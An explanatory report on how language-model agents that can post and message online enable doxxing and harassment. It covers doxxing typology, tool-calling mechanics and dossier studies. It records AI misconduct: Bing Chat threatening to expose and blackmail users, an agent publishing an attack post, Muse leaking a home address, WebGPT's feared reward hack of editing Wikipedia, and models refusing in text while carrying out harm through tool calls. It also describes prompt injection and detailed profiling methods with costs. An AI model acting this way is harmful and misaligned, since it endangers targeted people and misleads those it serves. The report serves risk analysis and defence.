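# Language models that can write to the internet, and the risk of automated doxxing and harassment

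## Doxxing, harassment and the arrival of agents that act online

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. At first, these assistants could only write to the person using them. Developers have since connected language models to search engines, browsers, email and social media, and have let them run in a loop, working towards a goal without a person directing each step. Such a system is usually called an agent. An agent with the right connections can find out who someone is, publish what it found and keep contacting that person, so it can take part in doxxing and harassment, which are both much older than agents.

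### What doxxing takes away

Doxxing is publishing someone's identity or personal details against their will, in a way that exposes them to harm. *Doxing*, by the philosopher David Douglas (2016), traces the word to "dropping documents" or "dropping dox", a form of revenge among outlaw hackers in the 1990s, who would uncover and reveal the identity of someone who tried to stay anonymous. Douglas defines the term more broadly, as any deliberate release of personal information onto the internet by a third party, including by journalists who unmask a pseudonymous figure without malice.

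On Douglas' account, a release of information is doxxing when it links one kind of knowledge about a person to another in a way that others can check, such as a pseudonym to a legal name or a legal name to an address. He gives the harmless example of someone who wore a pink tutu to a funeral. Telling a friend about it is gossip, but releasing a photograph of it is doxxing, because the photograph is evidence. The distinction matters for language models because they can retrieve true facts about a person and can also make facts up. An invented accusation may do just as much damage, but it should be classed as defamation.

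Douglas separates three forms of doxxing by what the exposed person loses. Deanonymizing doxxing reveals who is behind a pseudonym or an anonymous account and takes away anonymity. One of his examples is *Newsweek*'s attempt to name the creator of Bitcoin. Targeting doxxing reveals details that are usually private or hard to find, such as where someone lives, and takes away obscurity. Delegitimizing doxxing reveals intimate facts that discredit the person and takes away credibility. *Doxxing*, a scoping review of the research, rates this as the most sophisticated typology available.

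In practice, one form of doxxing leads to another. Once a pseudonym is linked to a name, the person's address is much easier to find. With the address, people can harass the target at home as well as online, and strangers can impersonate the target. The discrediting story gives people a motive for the harassment by offering reasons why the target deserves no respect.

Douglas accepts that revealing someone's identity or a discrediting fact about them can be right where it exposes wrongdoing and the public has an interest in knowing. Chinese internet users, for example, have published officials' travel expenses, exposing trips to tourist attractions at public cost. He argues that whoever publishes may reveal only as much as is needed to show the wrong. A home address will rarely be necessary. Safeguards are difficult to build because the research behind a justified exposure and the research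 behind a vindictive one can look the same until someone publishes the result.

Harassment is repeated or coordinated hostility toward a person, whether in messages to them or in material published about them. One rude message is not harassment, but a hundred from one sender are, and so are a hundred from different people acting together. Doxxing often starts harassment, because it tells a crowd whom to contact and where. Douglas applies to doxxing three factors that the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks identified as making online sexual harassment worse: the attackers stay anonymous, the material is easy to reach and so draws in more attackers, and it is very hard to remove, so a search for the target's name may bring up the abuse for years.

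Practical obscurity protects most people from doxxing and harassment, though they never think about it. Information about them is public, but it is scattered and takes effort to collect. For example, a woman may catch the same bus every morning. The driver knows her stop, the man at the kiosk knows what time she passes, her colleagues know her surname, and her neighbours know which door is hers. None of this is secret, but a stranger would have to spend days asking around to learn all of it, and hardly any stranger would bother.

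The internet had weakened this protection well before language models arrived. Douglas wrote in 2016 that almost anyone with the desire and the time could build a dossier, a report on one person compiled from many sources. An agent can do the compiling for someone who has the desire but not the time.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

The worry that a language model might act against a particular person became public through an episode involving Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft gave to a select group of users in early February 2023 as part of a new version of its search engine Bing. The chatbot ran on technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Unlike ChatGPT, which at that time had no information about events after 2021, Bing Chat could search the web while it answered.

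TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes how Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later, he asked Bing what it knew about him. The reply correctly listed his publicly available personal details, then called him talented and curious, but also "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

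Bing Chat could not recall earlier conversations, so the grievance must have come from somewhere else. Most likely, the chatbot searched for his name, the results included his own posts about its rules, and those results became part of the text that the model was continuing. Futurism's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* (2023) printed an exchange in which the chatbot accused him of posting "some of my secrets" on Twitter.

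Von Hagen also told the chatbot that it was bluffing and could do nothing to him. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reproduced its answer that it could report his location to the authorities, "expose your personal information and reputation to the public" and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. No doxxing took place, but in Douglas' terms this is a threat of doxxing, which can serve as blackmail.

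Bing Chat also threatened Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, who recorded it telling him that it could blackmail, hack, expose and ruin him. The messages then disappeared from the screen. *AI #1*, a round-up of that week by the blogger thezvi, collects further cases. The chatbot threatened to expose an Associated Press reporter for allegedly spreading falsehoods about it. When Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* asked what destructive acts might satisfy its "shadow self", its list included opening fake social media accounts to troll and bully people.

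Roose had asked the chatbot for its dark wishes, and thezvi cautions against taking a text predictor's answers to such questions too seriously. Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions for derailing the model, and soon capped chats at five messages. Some of the chatbot's boasts were almost certainly empty. It also told a journalist that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, but offered no evidence. Von Hagen did not feel at risk, because the tool could do so little. It had read access, meaning that it could fetch information from the web. It lacked write access, the ability to change what other people see or receive online by posting, messaging or opening accounts, so its threats stayed in the chat window.

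He feared that in the long term an AI might be able to harm him. In the same article, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot". He expected later systems to be better at understanding their surroundings and manipulating people.

### What observers expected next

One specific argument at the time was that a hostile model could do damage if a computer ran its output as commands. Programmers had already written small tools that did this on the user's computer, using models that were weaker and more docile than Bing Chat. If Bing Chat's model were used instead, it might continue a quarrel with a command that crashes the machine, rather than with the insult it would write in a chat window. The computer would run the command whether or not the model "meant" it as an attack.

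There were three sensible objections to this: developers would train a model for such work to be less emotional, the user could reject a bad command, and a command that crashes a computer is easy to recognise. The reply was that all three protections would weaken. Better models could produce harmful commands that most users would not recognise, and people who had approved a thousand good suggestions would stop checking them or let the software act without asking.

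In February 2023, Toolformer, a model from researchers at Meta, learned to call outside software from within its own text. In March, researchers at Microsoft announced a plan to give language models access to millions of APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. Schneier and Sanders (2023) discussed that plan in *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, an essay published in *Wired* at the end of August. They imagined a model that looks up a stranger's phone number, impersonates the stranger to a bank and empties the account. Each step uses a simple tool, and the model only has to put the steps in order.

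The most useful part of the essay is its ranking of tools by risk. According to the essay, tools that look things up carry "a modicum of risk", while tools that send messages to anyone beyond the immediate user or operate physical things such as locks carry much larger risks. Combining the two kinds amplifies the risk of each. Bing Chat had only look-up tools, but they were enough for it to produce an accurate profile of von Hagen and a threat to publish it.

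Schneier and Sanders did not know how well models would handle tools, since nobody had built the models for that purpose. They suggested requiring a verified human in the loop for sensitive transactions, and they doubted that restraint by the leading companies would be enough, because open-source models were catching up. Their example was theft, and the command-line argument concerned damage to the user's own computer, so neither was a forecast of doxxing. But doxxing needs the combination they warned about, a search followed by a post.

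### Agents on private computers and in consumer apps

OpenClaw was the first agent of this kind to spread widely outside the large companies. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It is free software that anyone can install on their own computer, and it contains no language model. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains that the software lets an existing model, such as Anthropic's Claude, run commands and handle files, while the owner sends it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. The magazine's reporter asked his agent to install whatever it needed to make phone calls and then call him, and it did so before he had finished the article. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a program that runs in the background, activates itself at intervals, and browses the web and sends email while its owner sleeps. According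 to OpenClaw's own announcement, by the end of January 2026 the project had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. The release announced there also added support for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's supervision.

Agents for people who would never install one themselves arrived in September 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, at first for adults in the United States. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. Each dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser and access to over 4,000 apps through plugins. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge,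 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). They initially cost $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On the same day, they gained the ability to sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask" (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Muse lets users grant an "always allow" permission, so a consumer product now has a setting for something people had long worried about, which is users letting agents act without asking.

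### Three routes to harm

In the simplest case, an agent harms a target because a person told it to. An ex-partner, a stalker or a political opponent gives it a name and a purpose, and the agent does the searching, writing and sending. The motive isn't new, but the labour used to limit how many people acted on it and how long they kept going, and an agent weakens that limit.

An agent may also expose or attack someone without being asked to, either in pursuit of another goal or because it misjudges what it may share. Both happened in 2026. Willison (2026) reported that an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, published a post attacking a volunteer who had turned down its code. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Muse gave a seller's home address to a stranger.

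Finally, an outsider may hijack someone else's agent. The main technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator, the person or organisation that set it up and keeps it running. Steinberger called this an unsolved problem for the whole industry in the post that announced OpenClaw's name. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, thought the danger serious enough to make this class of software his pick for the next disaster on the scale of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Avoiding agents oneself offers little protection. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to an inbox also reads messages from friends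 and family, whether or not they agreed to it, and that whoever hijacks the agent may be able to get at those messages too.

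## How a model calls tools, and the step from reading to writing

A language model produces only text. To search the web or send an email, it writes a command in a fixed format, which developers call a tool call. A second program recognises the command, runs it and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. What the model can do to someone outside the conversation therefore depends on which commands that program accepts.

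### How Toolformer learned to call tools

Meta's *Toolformer* is now dated, but it shows the mechanism in a simple form. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn when a tool would help, without paying people to label thousands of examples. They used GPT-J, an existing model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web pages. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few sample sentences that contained calls, and GPT-J then inserted its own calls into the web pages. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, for instance, it inserted a question about that length just before the figure. The software picked the places where GPT-J gave a high probability to starting a call, sampled several possible calls for each place and executed them all.

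Many of these calls were useless. To sort them, the researchers measured how well GPT-J could predict the words that came next, with and without the call. They used a weighted loss:

L(z) = −Σₜ wₜ · ln p(xₜ | z, all earlier words)

Here x₀ is the first word after the call's position, x₁ is the second, and so on. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text, and p is the probability GPT-J gives to the word that actually follows. A word adds almost nothing to the loss when p is close to 1, and much more as p falls toward zero. The weights start at 1 and fall by 0.2 with each word, reaching zero at the sixth. They are divided by their sum, 3, so that they add up to 1. The first word gets a third of the total weight, which favours calls whose answer helps immediately.

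L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but not its result. The researchers kept a call for training only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that they chose for each tool. They included the call without its result because a question can give away what sort of answer is coming, and they wanted to reward only what the answer itself added.

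Suppose GPT-J is given the invented sentence "The town library opened in 1931 and has two floors." It inserts a question about the opening year just before "1931", and the tool answers correctly. Without the call, the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.01, which contributes ⅓ × 4.605 = 1.535 to the loss. With the question alone, it expects a year and gives "1931" a probability of 0.02, which contributes 1.304. With the answer as well, the probability rises to 0.9 and the contribution falls to 0.035. If the four remaining words are equally predictable in all three cases, they cancel out, and the answer lowers the loss by 1.304 − 0.035 = 1.269 compared with the question alone. The call is kept if the threshold is 1 but not if it is 2. A calendar call there would return today's date, which would not make "1931" easier to predict, so it would score about zero.

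In the real data, the question about the Nile scored 2.08. The filter was noisy, though. On a page with the heading "Catch this fast train to success!", GPT-J searched for those words and found a pop single from 1971, yet the call still scored 0.92. Stricter thresholds removed such cases but left fewer examples. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2 cut the question-answering examples from 51,987 to 5,135.

Finally, the researchers trained GPT-J on the same web pages with the surviving calls inserted. When the model writes a call, the software pauses the model, runs the call, inserts the answer and lets the model continue.

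Toolformer had five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, a translator, a calendar and a search engine for a stored copy of Wikipedia. None of them could change anything on the web. Toolformer also made at most one call per text and could not feed one tool's output into another.

The filter scored a call's result by how well it helped predict the next few words, regardless of the call's effect on people. A tool that posts a message usually returns little more than a confirmation, so the filter would probably have discarded most posts as uninformative, whether or not they were harmful.

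### What WebGPT's developers said about live web access

OpenAI had given a model live access to the web more than a year earlier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find words on a page and quote a passage as a reference. The software ignored any other output as an invalid action.

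People rated the answers partly by how well the references supported them, and training pushed the model towards higher ratings. The developers warned that, with access to web forms, the model "could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference". If the model stumbled on this trick during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, the training would probably reinforce it, even if no human had demonstrated it. Vandalism could therefore result from an ordinary goal combined with the ability to write to the web, without anyone intending it.

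The WebGPT paper rates the system's actual risk as very low, because it could interact with the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. The paper concedes that a capable enough system could find ways to widen its own privileges, but puts WebGPT far below that level. It argues that as models improve, developers should have to meet a rising burden of proof before giving them access to the web, even during training. It also suggests tripwire tests to give early warning of a model exploiting its access.

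OpenAI set a similar limit when it first gave ChatGPT a browser. According to *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the browsing tool could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, and could not perform operations such as submitting a form. OpenAI said this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. Even a GET request can send information to whoever runs the site, because the requested address can contain it. The same launch let ChatGPT use other companies' services through plugins, which could do more than read.

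### The loop inside a current agent

Toolformer made one tool call and moved on, whereas a current agent can make many in a row. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The list gives each tool's name, its description and the details that a call must supply. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a call, the software executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another call.

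Suppose someone asks an agent to book the library's meeting room for Thursday. The model first outputs a call to a search tool, with the library's name as the query. The software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to open one of the pages, which has an email address for bookings. It next outputs a call to an email tool, with that address as the recipient and a request for the room as the body. The software sends the email and adds a confirmation to the prompt. Finally, the model outputs a message to let the user know that the request has been sent.

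The model generates a search and an email in the same way, as a tool's name followed by some details. The operator can therefore give a model that only reads the ability to write by adding an entry to its list of tools, without a breakthrough in the model itself. The basic loop can execute a call without a person involved, although many products add an approval step.

Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns to the user. He also points out that the agent's output includes any changes made by those calls, as well as its closing message. In Codex, the changes are mostly edits to code. Codex restricts what its own command-line tool can access, but those restrictions do not cover tools the user has added from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

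Many of these added tools use MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. In *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined 177,436 MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that act, rather than only read or analyse, rose from about a quarter to 65%. Half of all downloads were of general-purpose tools for open environments such as the web, and nearly all of those could act. These figures don't show that agents are posting about people, because software development and IT accounted for 90% of downloads, and action tools include those that run code on their owner's machine.

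MCP lets a tool's developer label it as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The labels are only hints, so an untrustworthy supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Even accurate labels are poorly suited to doxxing, because the standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Publishing a stranger's address deletes nothing, so it counts as additive, and software that warns only about destructive actions would not flag it.

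### Credentials, memory and schedules

Even an agent that stops after each request can post something harmful. To keep posting, it needs a way to get back into its accounts, a record of what it was doing, and something to restart it.

Credentials are passwords or access keys that the software can use on the agent's behalf. They let an agent write from an account that looks like any other to the recipient. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on OpenClaw their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and virtual computers that ran around the clock. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks testing the agents and trying to break them.

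The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the agent saves notes in text files, which the software gives back to the model later. OpenClaw keeps a daily log and a longer-term file of things worth remembering. Bing Chat probably had to rediscover its quarrel with Marvin von Hagen through a search, but an agent with memory files can store a person's name, what it has found out and what it has already sent.

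The agent can also rewrite most of the files that steer it. OpenClaw's default instruction file, *AGENTS.md*, lists searching the web among the things that are safe to do freely, and puts emails, tweets and public posts under the heading "Ask first". This is a sensible distinction between read and write access, but it exists only as text in the model's prompt, which cannot enforce it. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agent can edit these files, including its own operating instructions.

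A schedule can start the loop without a user's request. By default, OpenClaw runs an agent every 30 minutes, points it to a checklist and lets it act on whatever needs attention. OpenClaw can also run jobs at fixed times and, according to its documentation, send their output straight to a chat channel. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks for its programming agent Claude Code that run on the company's servers and continue while the user's computer is off.

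*Agents of Chaos* reports that even with these parts combined, people initiated most of what the agents did. Scheduled jobs often failed to start. The agents rarely used their schedules to pursue a goal over time, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. An update fixed some of the faults partway through the study, but the researchers still saw no independent planning of this kind unless someone explicitly asked for it. The study also reports that the email accounts took significant human help, whereas *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind much of the study, says the agents set up their own email without being told how.

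That is evidence against an agent forming a grudge and pursuing it for months. It is less reassuring about people who want an agent to run such a campaign, because they will give it explicit instructions. The study also dates from February 2026, and the consumer agents released in September handle most of the setup for their users.

### Four setups compared

The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports that a system matched pseudonymous profiles to real people at a cost of one to four dollars per match. The nearest figure for the cost of writing comes from online surveys, which, like hostile posts, require an agent to read a page, compose text and submit it. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested nine agent configurations, with 40 runs each, on a questionnaire with ratings and several free-text answers. Where the researchers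 could work out a price, a completed run cost between $0.04 and $1.81. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer added at most the cost of electricity.

The other entries in the table below are inferences from how the loop works.

| | Chat only | Read access | Write access | Write access with memory and a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per target** | Close to nothing for the text, but the user has to find the facts | $1 to $4 to identify a pseudonymous profile, according to The Decoder | The cost of the search, plus perhaps cents to two dollars for each submission | The same to begin with, then a small charge for every later check or message |
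| **Human effort still needed** | Research, copying, posting and sending | Posting and sending | Stating the goal, supplying an account and perhaps approving actions | Setting it up once and repairing it when it breaks |
| **Reach** | The user | The user, though websites and search engines receive the queries | Anyone the account can message, and the public if it can post | The same people, again and again |
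| **Reversibility** | Nothing has left the chat | Nobody can make the user forget the findings | The operator can delete a post but not other people's copies | Deleting a post does not stop the next one, so someone must also stop the schedule |
| **Who can notice** | The user and the provider | The user and the provider, but hardly ever the target | The target, other recipients and the platform | The target and the platform, possibly before the operator |
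| **Who can be traced** | The user, through the provider's records | The user, through the provider's and perhaps the search service's records | The account, and then whoever supplied it if the platform has records | The account, though the link to a person may be months old |

An open-weight model on a private computer removes the provider from the last two rows, whichever column applies.

Reach and reversibility change most between the second column and the third. If the agent has only read access, a person still has to publish what it found, and may decide not to. With write access, the agent can find an address and post it in the same run. Memory and a schedule mostly affect how long the activity can continue, which matters more for harassment than for doxxing, since a single post is enough to expose someone.

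### Why a filter that reads text misses the harm

A common safeguard for chat assistants is a filter that checks the model's text and blocks threats, slurs or instructions for building weapons. This works fairly well when the words themselves are harmful. But the sentence "Maria has moved to 14 Mill Lane, the house with the green door" is helpful in a message to a friend who is bringing flowers, and doxxing when posted beneath a hundred furious comments about Maria. A filter that checks only the words must give the same result in both cases.

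Checking the rest of the call helps, because it names the tool and the recipient. Software can detect that a message is going to a public forum, but it can't determine from the call whether Maria agreed to this or what the forum's readers are likely to do with her address. Harassment can also depend on the number of messages. The fortieth "just checking whether you saw my last message" is no ruder than the first, so a filter that checks each message separately will pass them all.

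A model's written answer can also differ from what it does, so a filter that checks only the text can miss harmful actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with tools and found that every one sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. They still counted 219 such cases after adding safety reminders to the instructions.

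In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The model with the lowest figure scored low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

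We can't assume these percentages hold for doxxing, because the requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and the models were fairly small. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The scoring method is still useful, because the researchers ignored the model's tone and checked the contents of each call, including whether calls to tools that send things listed an unapproved outsider as the recipient.

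Even a check on every call can miss a harmful sequence of calls. AI Productivity, describing research led by Simon Lermen on identifying pseudonymous users, notes that summarising a profile, comparing it with others and ranking the candidates all look benign. Recruiters and librarians routinely do similar work. Posting a name is also ordinary, for example when congratulating a colleague. The harm arises only when the posted name is the one the search uncovered and the person had taken care to hide it.

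Model Context Protocol makes the same point about data theft. The risk of a tool that searches a person's email depends on what else the agent can do in that session. Memory can also spread the risk across sessions. If the agent saves a finding to a file on Monday and posts it on Thursday, a check of Thursday's session alone would find a short message and no search. Someone who reviewed both days would have a better chance of recognizing misuse, but would still have to work out whether the user was a stalker or a journalist.

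### What people and simple bots could already do

A sceptic can fairly reply that none of this is new. CyberScoop notes that police and intelligence analysts have long combined public sources to identify people online. Bots are old as well. A script of a few lines can send the same insult every hour for a year, and it is cheaper than any agent. Someone already being harassed by a mob of unpaid people may hardly notice one more sender.

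The older methods involved a trade-off. A person could understand a target, follow up a hint and find the remark that would hurt, but a person takes hours and either gets bored or has to be paid. A script can run indefinitely, but without any understanding of its targets. It sends messages to dead and live accounts alike, and the messages are so similar that a platform can block them with a simple rule. Schneier and Sanders saw the same split in ordering a pizza. Google's older Assistant could speak on the phone and fill in an online order form but couldn't choose the restaurant, while a chatbot could recommend toppings but couldn't place the order.

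An agent can read a reply, look something up and write a new message in response, at a cost much closer to a script's than to a human investigator's. The people most affected are probably those who aren't being targeted by a mob, and who could rely on practical obscurity until now.

The other novelty is that an agent with a loose goal and an email account can contact people its operator never had in mind, whereas a script does what its author wrote and a stalker knows what he is doing. The mildest case on record may be Mira, an agent at Bau Lab. According to its profile there, it began by emailing everyone in the lab and continued until somebody told it to stop.

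## Compiling a dossier on a named person

To publish a stranger's details, someone first has to find them, which was the slow part for most people. An agent can find them with only read access. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues describe an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online. They compared it with professional investigators and asked volunteers to judge the dossiers about themselves. The agent matched the investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost, but it made mistakes about nearly everyone.

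### From a name to a dossier

Suppose someone asks an agent about Tom Reed, an invented nurse in Leeds. The agent searches for his name, reads the results, decides what to look for next and searches again. It needs only a name and enough extra information to distinguish the person from others with the same name, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect a hostile stranger to start with similar information, typically a full name and an employer or university.

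The agent first has to distinguish the target from other people with the same name. A search for Tom Reed may turn up the nurse, a local councillor, an amateur runner and a man convicted of fraud in another city. The runner may or may not be the nurse. If the agent picks the wrong page, everything it finds by following that page will be about someone else.

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes this problem in a harmless setting, an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars. If the agent uses the wrong profile page, the error carries over into the publications, grants and final summary. The agent alternates between planning its next objective and searching for up to 25 turns, then assembles the dossier from its search record. A separate critique step flags gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources. Scholars are an easy case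 because they usually have an official page that a reviewer can confirm at a glance. A nurse may have no such page, and the person who ordered the dossier may not care enough to check.

Next, the agent links accounts and pages that belong to the same person. A running club's page might mention that its Tom Reed works at a hospital in Leeds, so he is probably the nurse. The club's photos might then lead to an account he keeps under a nickname. Linking is much harder when someone has tried to keep an account separate from their name, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can often link those accounts too.

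The agent also has to check its findings against each other. Chen and colleagues list conflicting and redundant evidence among the main difficulties in building such a system. Agreement between sources can mislead, because websites copy from one another. If five pages give the same wrong age for Reed and all took it from one old article, the agent has only one source. A contradiction is often more useful, since it may show that the agent has combined information about two people.

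### Facts that nobody wrote down

A dossier can do more harm when it goes beyond what people have stated about themselves. Chen and colleagues sort personal information into three tiers by how much work a machine must do to get it. The first tier is what a keyword search can find, such as an email address or a link to a profile. The second is what a single text implies. The third is what an agent can work out only by combining several sources.

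Their example of the second tier is a blog post. The writer complains that she always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn on her commute and that a shop now charges more for "34d", and she remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that she is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. Melbourne is known for hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand side of the road. 34D is a bra size. *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990 and 1991, so someone who watched it as a teenager would have been in her late forties in 2023.

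None of these clues is conclusive, because the writer could have been shopping for someone else and television channels repeat old series. But it is a good guess, and it narrows the search from everyone who writes in English to a fairly small group.

The example comes from a 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues on how language models infer personal attributes from text. Somebody still had to supply that text. Du, Li and colleagues automated the collection too in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses agents to gather a person's public activity on pseudonymous platforms and extract sensitive attributes from it.

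Agents differ most from a search engine in the third tier. Reed's hospital may have published a newsletter that mentions his night shifts. His running club may list him in the same race every Saturday, and his sister may have thanked him online for hosting her birthday, with a photo of the street. All three had ordinary reasons for posting, and nobody has published his address or routine, but a patient reader could work out a good part of both.

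Some of the real findings were of this kind. One volunteer's dossier contained overlapping timelines for a current and a former partner. The volunteer confirmed the overlap and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". For another volunteer, the agent worked out a home address from the family's email domain, which contained a shortened street name and the house number. That volunteer did not think the address was recorded anywhere on the internet. The agent linked a third volunteer to their father, although the volunteer said neither of them had ever publicly mentioned being related.

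Paleka and colleagues say that the agent sometimes went beyond web search, for example by inferring someone's time zone from the records created when programmers save changes to code. Few people would consider such records personal information. This makes the third tier hard to defend against, because a person deciding whether to post something would have to guess what it might reveal when combined with everything else, including what other people post later.

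### The test against private investigators

To compare the agent with professional investigators, the researchers hired three at an average of $72 an hour. Antipov reports that the investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, including questions about their family, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

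After about four hours per volunteer, the investigators had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, about 18 times less. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

The agent's later correct answers cost much more than its first ones. There were about 12.6 questions per volunteer, so a score of 55% means roughly seven correct answers. Each of these cost about $2.30 with the agent and about $41 with the investigators. Raising the agent's score from 55% to 78% cost another $54 per volunteer and added nearly three correct answers, at almost $19 each. Even these harder answers cost less than the investigators' average, but a fairer comparison would be with what the investigators would have charged for the hard ones alone, which nobody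 measured.

Set questions have an advantage over counting what a search finds, because missing answers lower the score. In the study of scholars' dossiers, by contrast, the researchers pooled the profiles that the agent and the people had found, so a profile that every search missed didn't count against anyone. Even with the larger budget, the agent here failed on more than a fifth of the questions.

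Seven people are a small sample. Even if all 88 answers were independent, chance alone could move a score of 55% by about ten percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is greater because the answers are not independent, since a person with a large online presence is easier to investigate on every question. The ratio of 18 is only a rough estimate, but the gap in cost is so wide that a larger sample would be unlikely to close it.

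The conditions also favoured the agent, because the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. An investigator might have learned from a neighbour in five minutes what took an agent 40 searches. But someone who wants to harass a stranger will rarely hire an investigator and would often be unwilling to knock on doors, so online work is the relevant part for that person.

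### The cost of profiling 10,000 people

The labor saved matters differently for one target than for many. An angry ex-partner who wants a dossier on one person might have spent the evenings needed to compile it by hand anyway, but someone who wanted to investigate everyone who had signed a petition would previously have needed a staff.

The volunteers in the second part of the study received fuller dossiers, which cost about $100 each. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours for comparable work, which comes to $2,160 at $72 an hour. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study whose title means roughly "AI can already dox everyone", rounds this to $2,200. The table multiplies these figures by 10,000.

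| Method | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigators, 55% of set questions** | $284 | $2.84 million |
| **Agent, 55% of set questions** | $16 | $160,000 |
| **Agent, 78% of set questions** | About $70 | About $700,000 |
| **Full dossier by a person, 30 hours** | $2,160 | $21.6 million |
| **Full dossier by the agent** | About $100 | About $1 million |

Compiling 10,000 dossiers by hand at 30 hours each would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people at 2,000 hours each. Hiring that many people for this work would be hard at any price, but many copies of an agent can run at the same time.

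Chen and colleagues report an even lower cost. They say their system, IcebergExplorer, builds a profile with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3, or under $30,000 for 10,000 people. They also found that it did better than human analysts. The 90% is the share of reported facts that were true, so it is not comparable to the 55% and 78%, which measure accuracy on questions chosen in advance. A system can score well on the first measure by reporting only what is easy to find.

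These totals hold only if the ten-thousandth dossier costs as much as the first. Websites might block so many queries, or a provider might notice them. The cost of running the models could also fall, and 爱范儿 says the researchers expect cheaper and better models to make this kind of investigation feasible for thousands of ordinary people.

When a dossier cost $2,000, it made sense for an abuser to pick a target before investigating. At $16 a person, an abuser could investigate a whole group and then pick out whoever has an affair, a debt or an estranged relative. Practical obscurity used to protect people whom nobody had a reason to investigate, but a search like this would include them too.

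### How volunteers judged their own dossiers

In the larger part of the study, the researchers obtained ethical approval and had the agent profile about 140 consenting volunteers. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Eighty-nine volunteers read their full dossier and completed a questionnaire.

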